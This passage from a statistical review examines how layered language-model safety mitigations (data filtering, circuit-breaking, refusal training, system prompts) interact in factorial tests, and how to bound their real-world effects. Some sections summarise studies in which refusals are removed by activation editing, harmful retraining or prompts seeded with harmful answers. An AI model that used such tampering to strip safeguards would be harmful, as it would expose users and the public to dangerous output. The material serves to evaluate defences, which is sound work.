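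Subtracting the published scores gives interactions of +6.03 points with circuit-breaking and +9.70 with the stronger version. O'Brien and colleagues compare the combined defences with the separate ones and conclude that the defences are complementary. The two formats have 868 and 1,076 questions, so each average has a sampling error of roughly 1 point, and the choice of questions is unlikely to explain an interaction of 6 points.

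"Complementary" here mainly means that the defences cover different attacks. In one test, the researchers gave the models 1,000 questions, each with the abstract of a scientific paper that contained the answer. Filtered models could use the abstract just as unfiltered ones could, because a model doesn't need to have learned a fact that the prompt supplies. Circuit-breaking made the models much worse at using the abstract. None of the defences withstood an attack that combined harmful retraining with supplied text.

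Filtering can therefore have a large effect when the model must answer from memory and almost none when the answer is supplied in the conversation. Conversations of the second kind will be more common in products with a search tool, so the benefit of filtering would differ between operators with and without one, even if their safeguards were identical. Defences that stop different harms also interact less than defences that stop the same ones, because neither stops harms that the other would have stopped. In this study, the effects of filtering and circuit-breaking mostly overlapped when the model answered from memory, and only circuit-breaking helped when the user supplied the facts.

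The result may not carry over to other kinds of harm. O'Brien and colleagues ran a second grid on two 1.7-billion-parameter models from the *Safety Pretraining* project, one of which had been trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. They crossed model choice with circuit-breaking and other later training, and measured how often the models complied with harmful requests. Filtering gave little protection against harmful retraining and made the models considerably more vulnerable to prompts containing examples of harmful answers. Circuit-breaking worked on both models.

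The researchers suggest that filtering works against precise knowledge, which a model can learn only from particular documents, but not against tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to comply. This would fit Li and colleagues' finding that clean data made models more toxic once other mitigations were in place. But the researchers proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and the two sets of models also differ in size and training.

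### Stages of safety pretraining

Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025), in *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, tested models from the same project to see which training measures survive tampering. They used six versions:

1. unfiltered text
2. only the safest text
3. the safest text plus unsafe passages rephrased as educational ones
4. version 3 plus tags that mark harmful content
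5. version 3 plus examples of refusals
6. version 3 plus both tags and refusals

Most combinations of the mitigations are untested, but the last four versions form a complete two-by-two test of tags and refusals for a model already trained on filtered and rephrased data.

The researchers tested each version as released and again after an edit to its internal activations that suppresses refusals. People who run open-weight models can make such edits without retraining, so the developer doesn't control whether they are made. Each model received 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts, and a language model judged whether each answer was a refusal. Two people labelled a sample of 200 answers and agreed on 195, and the judge's labels closely matched theirs.

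Before the edit, version 3 refused more harmful prompts than any other version, but afterward it answered many of them. Refusals fell less in the versions with tags or refusal examples, and least in the version with both. Testing only the unedited models would therefore have suggested that tags and refusal examples did not help the models refuse harmful prompts, although they helped considerably once someone had tampered with the model.

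Agnihotri and colleagues infer these differences from bar charts of counts and do not report a test of the interaction between tags and refusals. Such a test would be weak with only 50 prompts. A refusal rate of 80% measured on 50 prompts has a standard error of 5.7 points, and an interaction calculated from four such rates has a standard error of about 11 points if the answers are independent. Using the same prompts in every cell may reduce the interaction's standard error somewhat.

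One of their conclusions also goes beyond the combinations they tested. They describe safety training based only on refusals as the easiest to neutralise, but none of the six versions uses refusal examples without also using filtered and rephrased data. In the comparison they could make, adding refusals made the model more robust.

### System prompts

Prompts are cheap to cross, and the two studies of them already mentioned both ran full grids. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* is the only one of the studies in this section to report a two-by-two interaction as a number. It repeated its test on a second Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with these results for recall:

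| | Neutral user prompt | Security-minded user prompt | Effect of user prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral system prompt | 45.1% | 71.1% | +26.0 |
| Security-minded system prompt | 97.8% | 93.1% | −4.7 |

The interaction is −30.7 points, compared with −27.4 for Gemini 3 Flash. Much of it comes from a ceiling effect, because recall was already 97.8% and could rise by only 2.2 points. Even a perfect score in the last cell would have left an interaction of −23.8 points. But recall fell on both models, which a ceiling can't explain. Because the pattern appears on both, it is less likely to be a fluke of one model, although the two come from the same developer and probably share some of their training.

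*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* covers far more combinations but reports less about interactions. It crossed eight families of prompt and three levels of clarity with 13 existing models, for 312 combinations. For each, it calculated how well the model's refusals distinguished unsafe requests from safe ones and how readily the model refused overall. The prompts mostly changed how readily the models refused. All 13 models refused more readily under prompts that put refusal first than under prompts that put answering first.

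The main statistical analysis estimates an average effect for each model, family and level of clarity. It includes no interaction terms, so any interaction between these factors ends up in the error term. The prompts usually have effects in the same direction across models, but this doesn't show that the effects are equally large.

The study did test one interaction. It sorted about 2.4 million responses into six types, such as refusing, answering and asking for clarification, and found that the effect of a clearer prompt on the mix of types depended on the prompt's family. With so many responses, a test can detect an interaction too small to matter. The test also treated responses to the same requests as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

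The study also does not measure how system prompts interact with refusal training. The 13 models differ in their makers, sizes and training, and the researchers did not switch safety training on and off in any of them. If a prompt works better on one model than on another, refusal training is only one possible reason. The three most advanced models received only 28 to 30 requests for this analysis, while the other ten received 850.

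### Order and timing

A factorial table has one cell for "both mitigations", but some mitigations give different results depending on which the developer applies first. Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Composable Interventions for Language Models* for three kinds of change to a finished model. Knowledge editing replaces particular facts, unlearning makes the model forget a dangerous subject, and compression shrinks the model so that it needs fewer computing resources to run. They tested 417 combinations, mainly on Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, and applied each pair in both orders.

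One pairing combined editing facts by retraining the model on them with an unlearning method called gradient difference. The edits succeeded at a rate of 0.99 (on a scale from 0 to 1) in the better order and 0.32 in the worse order. With a different unlearning method, which disturbs the model's internal representation of the subject, the order changed the success rate of the same edits by only 0.01. "Editing plus unlearning" thus covers at least four treatments here, and a tester who ran each pairing in only one order would not know how much the interaction depended on the order.

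Compression often weakened editing and unlearning. Edits worked less well the more the researchers compressed the model, and unlearning was generally harder on a model that they had already compressed. This damage could fail to show up on a test of general knowledge. When the researchers combined MEMIT, an editing method, with Wanda, a compression method, the order in which they applied them changed the success of edits by 0.24 but did not change the general knowledge score.

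Kolbeinsson and colleagues measured the error that remains when two methods are applied in the better order, and the gap between the two orders. Neither measure is an interaction in the factorial sense, which is the difference between one method's effect with and without the other. In *Deep Ignorance*, the order was fixed because developers filter data before training and apply circuit-breaking afterwards. Order can still matter in current systems when a developer adds several rounds of later training.

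Timing can matter in a similar way. *CARE* (Hu, Huang et al., 2025) used a technique that steers a model away from the words an unsafe model would choose. Without it, 12.28% of responses were harmful. With the technique always on at full strength, the harmful rate fell to 6.55%, but the quality score, a win rate against a reference model, fell to 0.01. When a guard model watched the output and switched the technique on only after detecting a problem, the harmful rate fell to 4.57% and the quality score was 49.63. The guard alone would only have flagged problems, so almost all of its value comes from what it triggers. The guard-triggered version could also try up to five times to produce a safe answer, so the trigger was not the only difference between the two versions.

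### One training run per cell

Researchers need to repeat the training within each cell to tell an interaction from chance variation between training runs. They seldom do so when a mitigation acts during training. Agnihotri and colleagues had one model for each version, and Li and colleagues trained two for each mixture. For the nine cells of their main grid, O'Brien and colleagues did only three full training runs, one for each data setting, and applied circuit-breaking to copies of those three models.

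Cost is the obvious reason. O'Brien and colleagues report that each full run took about 15,600 hours of processor time, or five days on 128 high-end chips, and that the contract covering all their runs came to $476,000. They repeated their attacks three or four times but did not repeat the training.

Small differences are the hardest to interpret without repeated runs. O'Brien and colleagues also ran a two-by-two test of filter strength in the main and final phases of training, with one run per combination. A stricter filter in the final phase lowered the biology score by 0.48 points when the main-phase filter was strict and raised it by 0.47 points when it was less strict. With so few runs, we can't tell whether this reversal is an interaction or chance variation. All four models had some filtering in both phases, so the test also doesn't show the effect of filtering only one phase.

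The large interaction between filtering and circuit-breaking is more certain, partly because the cells share training runs. If the filtered model happened to score 2 points too low and its circuit-broken copy inherited that error, both estimates of filtering's effect would be off by 2 points, but the difference between them would be unaffected. The errors cancel only partly when scores are close to guessing, because scores near that level can't fall much further.

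Sharing training runs between cells also reduces the computation needed for repetition. If every cell needed its own full training run, a two-by-two test with four runs per cell would take sixteen. With filtering and circuit-breaking it would take eight, four on filtered data and four on unfiltered data, because the researchers could apply circuit-breaking to copies of the trained models. If each run took as long as the original ones, the eight would use about 125,000 hours of processor time. Prompts and filters need no training runs, but tests on one model don't show how their performance would change after retraining. SecureBio's results for GPT-6.2 Astra suggest that the change can be large.

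## Assumptions that would identify the effect

When operators or users set B, even an exact measurement of the interaction does not determine the single-intervention effect. Any one of four further assumptions is enough to determine it: B does not affect the outcome, B and the outcome have no unrecorded common cause, A and B do not interact in any unit, or each mitigation has the same effects in every unit. The last three also require that changing A does not change B.

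### No effect of the other mitigation

Suppose that B makes no difference to the outcome of any unit, so Y_a0 = Y_a1. Whatever value B takes naturally, Y_a then equals both, and

E[Y_a] = E[Y_a0] = E[Y_a1]

The tester can estimate the effect of A with B on, with B off, or as any weighted average of the two. It doesn't matter who chooses B or whether they change it in response to A.

Duarte gives the example of brand-name and generic versions of a drug. Patients with better insurance may receive the brand more often and also be healthier, but both versions contain the same active ingredient. Researchers can therefore fix the version to make a trial more realistic without biasing the result. They can probably treat the name an operator gives its chatbot the same way in a safety test.

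A useful mitigation can have no effect on the outcome being studied. For example, a filter that screens only for malicious code probably doesn't change how often a model gives dangerous medical advice.

The assumption can fail even when average harm rates are the same with and without the other mitigation. Suppose that half of operators normally write a safety prompt. Without refusal training, the prompt lowers their harm rate from 30% to 10% but would raise the other operators' rate from 10% to 30%. With refusal training, the rate is 10% for everyone. The test averages are then 20% without refusal training and 10% with it, whether or not the prompt is present. The prompt appears to do nothing, and refusal training appears to lower the harm rate by 10 percentage points. In ordinary use, however, refusal training has no effect, because every operator's rate is already 10% without it. Testers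 who send the same requests through every cell can look for such offsetting changes in individual requests, although they need several runs of each request because a model's answers vary.

### No unrecorded common cause

Now suppose that B does affect the outcome, but operators who write a safety prompt would have the same average outcomes as other operators under the same settings. The test's averages then hold for both groups, so

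E[Y_a] = (1 − p)E[Y_a0] + pE[Y_a1]

The usage-weighted effect, with p taken from production data, is then the single-intervention effect.

Operators with and without prompts are unlikely to be alike overall, but they may be alike within groups that the developer can record, such as sectors. The developer can then weight the simple effects by prompt use within each sector and average the results over sectors. Here is an invented example for refusal training:

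| Sector | Share of deployments | Share with a prompt | Effect without the prompt | Effect with the prompt | Effect weighted by use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 50% | 80% | −20 | −4 | −7.2 |
| Programming | 50% | 20% | −4 | −2 | −3.6 |

The average of the last column is −5.4 points. A developer who ignored sectors would find effects of −12 and −3 points and weight them equally, because half of deployments have a prompt, which gives −7.5. That overstates the effect because refusal training helps most in education deployments without a prompt, which are rare.

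For this to work, the tester has to record the sector of every test deployment and run all the cells in each sector. The recorded characteristics must also be fixed before the mitigations take effect. The tester can use the topic of a user's first message but not the wording of later messages, because a prompt can change how the user replies.

The assumption is more plausible when B is a specific programme than when it is a general factor. Duarte illustrates this distinction with an experiment in Kenya that tested free school uniforms and a national HIV curriculum. Pupils got that curriculum only if someone ran the programme for them, so their own circumstances need not have influenced who received it. HIV education in general can reach pupils in many ways, and those who get it may differ from those who don't. Similarly, a new filter that a developer switches on for randomly chosen customers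 has no common cause with harm, but "output filtering" in general includes filters that worried operators built for themselves.

Safety prompts are closer to the general factor, because operators know things about their users that a sector label doesn't show. A developer of a closed model can record more than the sector, such as the share of each operator's requests that a classifier flags as dangerous. It can also check part of the assumption by comparing harm rates in production with those in the matching test cells, as before, but within each sector. In the running example these rates differ, so the assumption fails unless recorded characteristics explain the gap. For open-weight models the developer has no such records, and the confounding is probably strong.

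### Population weights in survey experiments

Political scientists face the same weighting problem in conjoint experiments, in which respondents choose between invented profiles with randomised attributes. *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis* (de la Cuesta, Egami and Imai, 2022) reviewed articles from 2014 to 2018 and found that 88% gave every level of every attribute the same probability. It proposes averaging over the profiles that occur in a target population instead. It shows that this average differs from the equal-probability one only if the attribute of interest interacts with others and the population's profiles differ from the experiment's.

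De la Cuesta and colleagues' main example is a study by Ono and Burden, in which 1,583 people each judged ten pairs of political candidates with thirteen attributes. When all values of an attribute were equally likely, being a woman changed a congressional candidate's support by −0.09 percentage points. De la Cuesta and colleagues reweighted the profiles to resemble actual legislators, and estimated an effect of +5.69 points for Democrats and −1.98 for Republicans. In the equal-probability design, two thirds of the Republican candidates had a neutral or pro-choice position on abortion, which only 3 of 296 real Republican legislators held. Both reweighted estimates come from experiments simulated with a regression fitted to the original answers, so they depend on that regression being right. Reweighting made little difference for presidential candidates, because gender hardly interacted with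 the other attributes.

Weighting is enough in a survey because the researchers want the average respondent's reaction to realistic profiles, and respondents don't choose which profiles they see. Operators do choose their prompts, so their case is closer to a real election, where conservative districts have both different candidates and different voters, and population weights alone would not give the effect of a candidate's gender.

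If there are several other mitigations, a developer may also need to know how often they occur together. Suppose that refusal training reduces harm by 10 points where an operator has neither a safety prompt nor its own filter, and has no effect elsewhere. Half of operators have a prompt and half have a filter. If the same operators have both, half have neither and the average effect is −5 points. If the two are independent, a quarter have neither and the average effect is −2.5 points. If every operator has exactly one, the effect is zero. De la Cuesta and colleagues note that knowing each attribute's share separately is sufficient only if no three attributes interact. Safeguards that substitute for one another, as in this example, violate that condition.

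Reweighting also reduces precision. If half of test conversations include a prompt but 90% do in use, the weights are 1.8 for conversations with a prompt and 0.2 for those without. By de la Cuesta and colleagues' formula, (Σw)²/Σw², the effective sample size is then only 61% of the nominal size.

### No interaction in any unit

A developer can avoid the question of who writes prompts by assuming that A has the same effect on each unit whether B is on or off:

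Y_10 − Y_00 = Y_11 − Y_01 for every unit

The effect may still vary from one unit to another. In ordinary use, the effect for a unit is the left-hand side if it doesn't have the prompt and the right-hand side if it does. Since the two sides are equal, the average effect over all units equals either simple effect in the test, and the developer needs no production data to estimate it.

The assumption must hold for every unit. In World 1 of the running example, the average interaction is zero, but the test result still has the wrong sign.

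The assumption is very restrictive for yes/no outcomes, such as whether a conversation has a harmful answer. Only six patterns have no interaction: the conversation is harmful under every setting, harmful under none, or determined entirely by one of the two mitigations, which either prevents the harm or causes it. The assumption therefore excludes every request that either refusal training or an output filter could stop on its own, although developers layer mitigations so that one can catch what another misses. If neither mitigation ever causes harm, the first invented test, with its interaction of +10 points, must contain at least 10% of conversations in which either mitigation alone would prevent the harm.

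The evidence on layered safeguards counts against the assumption. The assumption is more plausible when two mitigations address separate harms, or when the outcome is something other than harm. For example, an output filter may add about the same cost to each answer whatever the system prompt contains. An input filter, however, also saves the cost of answering any request it blocks.

Some safeguards may instead remove a fixed proportion of harm. If refusal training halved the harm rate in every deployment, with or without a prompt, it would also halve the overall rate in use, for example from 25% to 12.5%, whoever wrote the prompts. This requires the proportion to be the same in every deployment. If it varies, the overall reduction depends on whether refusal training works best where most of the remaining harm occurs.

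### An effect without a level

A developer may want the level, E[Y_a], as well as the effect, for instance to check whether the harm rate after refusal training will be below a target. If refusal training is not yet in use, production data give E[Y_0], and adding the effect gives E[Y_1]. In the running example, a developer who assumed no interaction would predict a harm rate of 25% − 10 points = 15%, which is correct in World 2.

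If some operators already have refusal training, the assumption identifies the effect but not the level. Duarte states this result. The two models in Duarte's proof don't produce identical test data, but another example confirms the result. Suppose half of operators have both refusal training and a safety prompt, and half have neither. In every deployment, the harm rate is 30% with neither mitigation and 10% with both. Two possible worlds fit these rates but differ in which mitigation causes the reduction.

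| | Operators who have both | Operators who have neither | Rate if all have refusal training | Rate if none do | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World 5 | Only refusal training works | Only the prompt works | 20% | 30% | −10 |
| World 6 | Only the prompt works | Only refusal training works | 10% | 20% | −10 |

In both worlds, the average harm rate in tests is 30% with neither mitigation, 20% with either one alone and 10% with both. The harm rate in production is 10% for operators who have both and 30% for the rest. A developer could be sure of the 10-point benefit but could not tell whether universal refusal training would leave a harm rate of 20% or 10%.

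### The same effects in every unit

Another way to justify usage weighting is to assume that units differ in how harmful their outcomes are but not in how much the mitigations change them:

Y = β₀ + β₁A + β₂B + β₃AB + u

The four β coefficients are the same for every unit, and u contains everything else about the unit. If u averages zero and B is on in a share p of use, then

E[Y_a] = β₀ + β₁a + β₂p + β₃ap

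The usage-weighted effect of A is β₁ + β₃p. Hidden causes may influence both B and the error u. For example, operators with riskier users may write more prompts. The error cancels out of the effect of A because it is the same with A on or off.

The equation assumes a constant effect, so it cannot describe yes/no harms. In the first invented test, the filter's effect without the prompt was −12 points, so β₁ would be −0.12. But a single conversation's outcome can change only by −1, 0 or 1, so the effect must vary between conversations. If the unit is a deployment and the outcome is its harm rate, a constant effect is possible, although a 5% harm rate can't fall by 12 points.

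A regression on A, B and their product reproduces the four cell averages exactly, however much the effects vary between units, so a good fit does not show that the real process is linear. This is why Duarte stresses that the process itself must be linear, not just the averages.

Usage weighting can still be right when the effects vary. It is enough, by the earlier error formula, that the average interaction is the same for operators who normally write a prompt and those who don't. A developer could defend this weaker assumption for mitigations whose effects have little to do with why operators write prompts. But operators may well write prompts because they expect them to work, and refusal training adds less when a prompt already works well.

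### What each combination of data identifies

Duarte summarises these results in two tables. The first, condensed below, concerns assumptions about how A and B produce the outcome. An asterisk marks an entry that needs correction.

| Data | Wanted | No assumption | No interaction | Same effects in every unit | Both assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factorial only | Effect | No | Yes | No | Yes |
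| Factorial only | Level | No | No | No | Yes* |
| Production only | Either | No | No | No | No |
| Both | Effect | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Both | Level | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The second concerns hidden common causes, and gives results for the level. The effect follows whenever both levels are known.

| Assumption | Production only | Factorial only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | No |
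| B does not affect the outcome | No | Yes | Yes |
| B and the outcome have no hidden common cause | No | No | Yes |
| Neither A nor B has a hidden common cause with the outcome | Yes | Yes* | Yes |

At one point, Duarte's text says that both kinds of data are required to identify the effect under the assumption of no interaction. According to the first table and the formal proof, the factorial test alone is enough. The derivation above supports the table.

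The entries with asterisks overstate what a factorial test can identify, because the test doesn't measure how often B is on in use. In the running example, the average is 40% with refusal training alone and 10% with both mitigations, so the level after refusal training is 40 − 30p, where p is the share of operators who write a prompt. That is 25% if half of them do and 34% if a fifth do. Factorial data alone would be enough only if the tester already knew p or if B made no difference on average.

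### Additive noise

In machine learning, Jeunen and colleagues have studied the same problem for treatments that can take any numerical value, such as doses. They prove that production data and joint experiments together identify the effect of each treatment alone, under two main conditions. The treatments must not affect one another, and the hidden causes must enter every equation as added noise with a joint Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. The noise terms may be correlated, which allows confounding, and the treatments' effects on the outcome may interact in any way.

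The average effect of treatment X₁ takes three steps:

1. A joint experiment gives the average outcome f(x₁, x₂) for each pair of settings.
2. Production data show how often each value of X₂ occurs.
3. The researchers average f(x₁, X₂) over those values, for each x₁ they want to compare.

The outcome's noise has the same average at every x₁, so it cancels from the comparison, which is again usage weighting. When each treatment is either on or off, any f can be written with the four β coefficients, so the outcome equation is equivalent to assuming equal effects in every unit. The average effect doesn't depend on the Gaussian distribution, but that assumption helps identify the effect of X₁ among units with a particular natural value of X₂.

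Jeunen and colleagues tested their method on simulated data with four treatments. Given production data and experiments on three pairs of treatments, it accurately predicted outcomes for all sixteen possible sets of interventions, including twelve it had not seen. A second test used patient characteristics from a large stroke trial but an invented formula for the outcome. Because the researchers generated the outcomes in both tests with additive Gaussian noise, the results show that the method works when its assumptions hold, but not how often real treatments meet them.

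The method can't recover the effect of a treatment that changes another treatment. In the pair of models described earlier, X₁ changes X₂, so the method fails for X₁ even though all the noise is additive and Gaussian. It can still recover the effect of X₂, because setting X₂ doesn't influence X₁ and so leaves it at the values seen in production. If refusal training leads operators to drop their prompts, a developer who accepted the other assumptions could estimate the effect of changing the prompt alone, but not the effect of changing refusal training alone.

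Jeunen and colleagues also give a pair of yes/no models to show that the problem arises without additive noise. The pair is weaker evidence than it may seem, because setting X₁ alone has the same effect on the average outcome in both models. They differ only in how the outcome and X₂ occur together.

*Identification of Average Causal Effects in Confounded Additive Noise Models* (Elahi, Ghasemi and Kocaoglu, 2024) allows treatments to affect one another but requires further experiments that set the direct causes of each treatment. If refusal training is the only treatment that affects prompts, the extra experiment intervenes only on refusal training, which is the single-intervention test the developer was trying to avoid. The approach is more useful with many treatments, where a fairly small set of experiments can identify the effects of every subset.

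### Predicting combinations from single tests

Some researchers work in the opposite direction, predicting the effect of a combination from tests that set one treatment at a time. This would save effort, since ten mitigations need only ten such tests but have 1,024 combinations. *Learning Joint Nonlinear Effects from Single-variable Interventions* (Saengkyongam and Silva, 2020) proves that single tests and production data do not generally identify the joint effect. It describes two models with yes/no variables that give the same results in production and in every single test, but different results when an experimenter switches the first treatment off and the second on.

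Under additive Gaussian noise, Saengkyongam and Silva can identify the joint effect even if the treatments affect one another. They use tests that set one treatment at a time. Setting only the first treatment shows directly how the second responds, which joint experiments don't show. Their proof covers only continuous variables, so it doesn't apply to mitigations that are either on or off.

*Learning Joint Interventional Effects from Single-Variable Interventions in Additive Models* (Kekić, Garrido Mejia and Schölkopf, 2025) allows on/off treatments and noise with any distribution, but assumes that the outcome is a sum of separate contributions from each treatment. Each treatment may share a hidden cause with the outcome, but those causes must be independent of one another. This condition would fail if an operator added both a prompt and a filter because its users were risky. Every combination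 of treatments must also already occur in ordinary use, so the method can't predict the effect of adding a mitigation that no operator has used yet.

Kekić and colleagues suggest that effects may add up for drug combinations and advertising channels. Layered safeguards are a much less promising case because, in the first invented test, adding the two safeguards' effects would predict a negative harm rate for the pair.

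## Bounds and sensitivity analysis when the assumptions are doubtful

A developer that cannot defend any of these assumptions can still work out which effects are consistent with its data, which statisticians call partial identification. This produces a pair of bounds, the lowest and highest effects that fit the data and any remaining assumptions. Bounds are sharp if narrowing them would require more data or stronger assumptions.

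In *The Mixing Problem in Program Evaluation*, the economist Charles Manski (1993) asked what researchers can learn from experiments that give everyone the same treatment about a programme in which treatment varies from person to person. A factorial test raises the same question about safety prompts.

### From the least information to the most

In the running example, the test's harm rates are 50% with neither mitigation, 20% with the prompt only, 40% with refusal training only and 10% with both. Here the unit is the conversation, so each outcome is either harmful or not. Half of conversations normally include a prompt.

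Suppose first that the developer has only the factorial test. Let q₀ and q₁ be the harm rates with refusal training when the prompt is off and on (40% and 10%). A conversation can be harmful in ordinary use only if it would be harmful under at least one of these settings, which is true of at most 40% + 10% = 50% of conversations. If the two rates added up to more than 100%, some conversations would be harmful under both settings, and so harmful whatever the operator did. Therefore

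max(0, q₀ + q₁ − 1) ≤ E[Y_1] ≤ min(1, q₀ + q₁)

which here means 0% to 50%. The same reasoning puts E[Y_0], the harm rate without refusal training, between 0% and 70%. The effect of refusal training could then be anything from −70 to +50 points.

Duarte gives general formulas for these bounds. In one expression for the lower bound, the main text has a minus sign where the appendix correctly has a plus. With the minus sign, the lower bound in this example would be −30 points instead of −70.

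Next, the developer learns p_b, the share of conversations that naturally have prompt setting b. Harmful conversations with that setting can't outnumber all the conversations that have it, or all those that would be harmful under it. Adding over the two settings gives

Σ_b max(0, q_b + p_b − 1) ≤ E[Y_1] ≤ Σ_b min(q_b, p_b)

With half of conversations in each setting, the bounds are still 0% to 50%. Usage weighting requires usage shares, but they don't narrow the bounds in this example.

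The production harm rate is much more useful. Nobody has refusal training yet, so production data show that E[Y_0] is 25%. The effect must therefore lie between 0 − 25 = −25 and 50 − 25 = +25 points. At the upper end, refusal training raises the harm rate from 40% to 80% in group N, whose operators normally omit the prompt, and from 10% to 20% in group P, whose operators write one. At the lower end, it eliminates harm in ordinary use. The earlier calculation for this example gave −20 to +20 points because it assumed that group P's rate would stay at 10%.

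Finally, suppose that refusal training never makes a conversation more harmful, with or without the prompt. The effect then can't be positive. It can't be very negative either, for two reasons:

- Without the prompt, refusal training prevents harm in 10% of all conversations. At best, all of these are in group N, where they count in ordinary use.
- With the prompt, it also prevents harm in 10% of all conversations. But only 5% of all conversations are harmful ones in group P, so at most 5% can count.

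The greatest possible reduction is therefore 15 points.

| What the developer knows or assumes | Harm rate with refusal training | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Factorial test only | 0% to 50% | −70 to +50 |
| Also that half of conversations carry a prompt | 0% to 50% | −70 to +50 |
| Also the production harm rate of 25% | 0% to 50% | −25 to +25 |
| Also that refusal training never adds harm | 10% to 25% | −15 to 0 |
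| No interaction in any conversation, instead | 15% | −10 |

Assuming that the prompt never adds harm either would not narrow the −15 to 0 range any further.

### When the other mitigation is nearly constant

Usage shares help more when they are lopsided. The table below shows the formula's results for the same test data as the share of conversations that lack a prompt changes.

| Share without a prompt | Harm rate with refusal training |
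|---|---|
| 50% | 0% to 50% |
| 80% | 20% to 50% |
| 90% | 30% to 50% |
| 95% | 35% to 45% |
| 99% | 39% to 41% |

The range is never wider than twice the share of the rarer setting. A similar rule applies to the effect. The prompt can change the effect of refusal training only in conversations that carry it, and by at most 2 in each, because the effect on a single conversation ranges from −1 to +1. If 5% of conversations carry a prompt, the single-intervention effect is within 10 points of the effect without the prompt. Since the effect without the prompt is −10 points, the single-intervention effect lies between −20 and 0. The developer can calculate this range without production harm rates.

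*Treatment Choice in Heterogeneous Populations Using Experiments without Covariate Data* (Manski, 1998) found the same pattern in data from the Perry Preschool Project, an experiment with low-income children in Michigan. By age 19, 67% of the children who attended the preschool had finished high school, compared with 49% of the others. The paper considered a policy of offering preschool only to children who did not live with both parents. If those children made up half the population, any graduation rate from 17% to 99% under the policy would be consistent with the experiment's results. If they made up 90%, the range would be 57% to 77%.

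A range of a few percentage points is still too wide when harm is rare. In the earlier open-weight example, only 2% of conversations used a model without refusal training, so refusal training was nearly constant. Even assuming that data filtering never adds harm, the factorial results and usage shares are consistent with it preventing anywhere from 0 to about 4,600 harmful answers per million conversations. The true figure was 4,020, which is within these bounds but far from the usage-weighted estimate of 303. Still, a developer could not use the bounds to decide whether filtering was worthwhile.

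### When "never more harmful" is credible

In the running example, assuming that a mitigation never adds harm removed the positive half of the range, so a developer needs a good reason to assume it.

The assumption that a mitigation never increases harm is easiest to defend for an output filter in a single exchange, because blocking an answer can't make it more dangerous. It is harder to defend over a longer conversation, because a user whose request is blocked may reword it and get a more harmful answer than the first one. The assumption can also fail if harm includes failing to give urgent medical advice, since the filter may block a good answer.

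The assumption that a mitigation can only help is harder to defend when the mitigation changes the model or its instructions. Li and colleagues found that clean training data made models more toxic once a safety prompt was in place. In the Gemini tests, security-minded wording in the user's prompt lowered recall when the system prompt was already security-minded. Both are average results, so backfiring was not limited to a few odd cases. Assuming that these mitigations could only help would have ruled out the observed effects.

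A factorial test can refute the assumption, as those did, but it can't confirm it. In the running example, refusal training lowers harm from 50% to 40% when there is no prompt. It might prevent harm in 10% of conversations and cause it in none, or prevent harm in 50% and cause it in a different 40%. *What's the Harm?* (2022) is about bounds on the share of units that a treatment makes worse. Comparing individual requests across cells can narrow these bounds further.

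A language model can answer the same request differently each time, so the assumption that refusal training never adds harm may not hold in every conversation. The −15 to 0 range still holds if refusal training doesn't raise the average harm rate in either group N or group P, with or without the prompt. Assuming only that it doesn't raise the overall average would be too weak, because that is also true in World 1, where refusal training adds harm in ordinary use.

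The assumption must cover settings that operators don't normally choose. If it held only with each operator's usual prompt, refusal training could still add harm in group P when a tester removed the prompt, and the range would widen to −25 to 0. Duarte defines monotonicity in this weaker way, and the resulting formulas give the same wider range for the running example. The stronger version could fail for products that operators have built around a prompt.

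A developer can also allow for some backfiring. If refusal training adds harm in at most a share s of conversations, the effect in the running example lies between −15 − s and +s points, for s up to 10%. With s at 2%, the range is −17 to +2 points. This shows how much a small error in the assumption widens the range, and readers who think 2% is too optimistic can substitute their own figure.

### Allowing some units to interact

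The same approach works for the assumption that no unit has an interaction. Duarte proposes limiting the share of units that may have an interaction and finding the bounds for each limit. This sensitivity analysis shows how far the conclusion depends on the assumption.

If at most a share t of conversations have an interaction, the single-intervention effect is within 2t of either simple effect, because an interaction in one conversation can be at most 2 in size. Both simple effects are −10 percentage points here, so refusal training must reduce harm if fewer than 5% of conversations have an interaction.

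This margin is safe but wider than necessary. Let I be the interaction in a conversation, and let s be +1 if the conversation normally has a prompt and −1 if it doesn't. As long as refusal training doesn't change who writes a prompt,

single-intervention effect − main effect = ½E[I × s]

The right-hand side is between −t and t, so the single-intervention effect is within t of the main effect. In the running example, the sign of the effect is therefore certain as long as fewer than 10% of conversations have an interaction. At exactly 10%, the effect would be zero if refusal training and the prompt cancelled each other out in 5% of conversations, all with prompts, and each caused harm by itself in another 5%, all without prompts.

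Duarte (2026), in *A General Approach for Assessing Sensitivity to Violations of Causal Assumptions*, uses the term "robustness value" for the point at which the sign becomes uncertain. The method applies to many other assumptions. Duarte gives an example from voting research, where analysts often assume that no one reacts to a reminder to vote by staying at home. They can instead ask how many people would have to react this way before the study's conclusion failed.

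Duarte's paper on factorial experiments illustrates the analysis with simulated data in which the true effect of A is +0.58 and no unit has an interaction. An analyst who didn't know this, but was willing to assume that at most 15% of units had one, would get bounds entirely above zero. By the rule above, they can't extend beyond 0.43 and 0.73. (The paper sometimes calls the limited group "non-interactive" units, but it means the interactive ones.)

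Limits as low as 5% or 15% may be unrealistic for layered safeguards. In the first invented test, if the output filter never adds harm, at least 10% of conversations must have an interaction, so a limit of 5% would contradict the results.

That test can still give useful bounds if a mitigation never adds harm. Its effects on a conversation with and without the prompt then differ by at most 1, so the margin around the main effect shrinks from t, the share of conversations with an interaction, to t/2. With t at its minimum of 10%, the filter's effect lies within 5 points of −7, which is the range from −12 to −2 spanned by the simple effects. The range includes zero once t reaches 14%, only 4 points above the minimum. The developer would need evidence about individual requests to argue that the true share is below 14%.

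### When operators react

The bounds so far assume that refusal training leaves prompts as they were. Suppose instead that operators are alike but may change their prompts, as in the earlier version of the running example with a production harm rate of 35%. If p′ is the share of conversations with a prompt after the change, the harm rate will be 40 − 30p′ percent. A developer with no idea how operators will react has to consider every value of p′ from 0 to 1. The harm rate then lies between 10% and 40%, and the effect lies between −25 and +5 percentage points. The break-even share is still one sixth.

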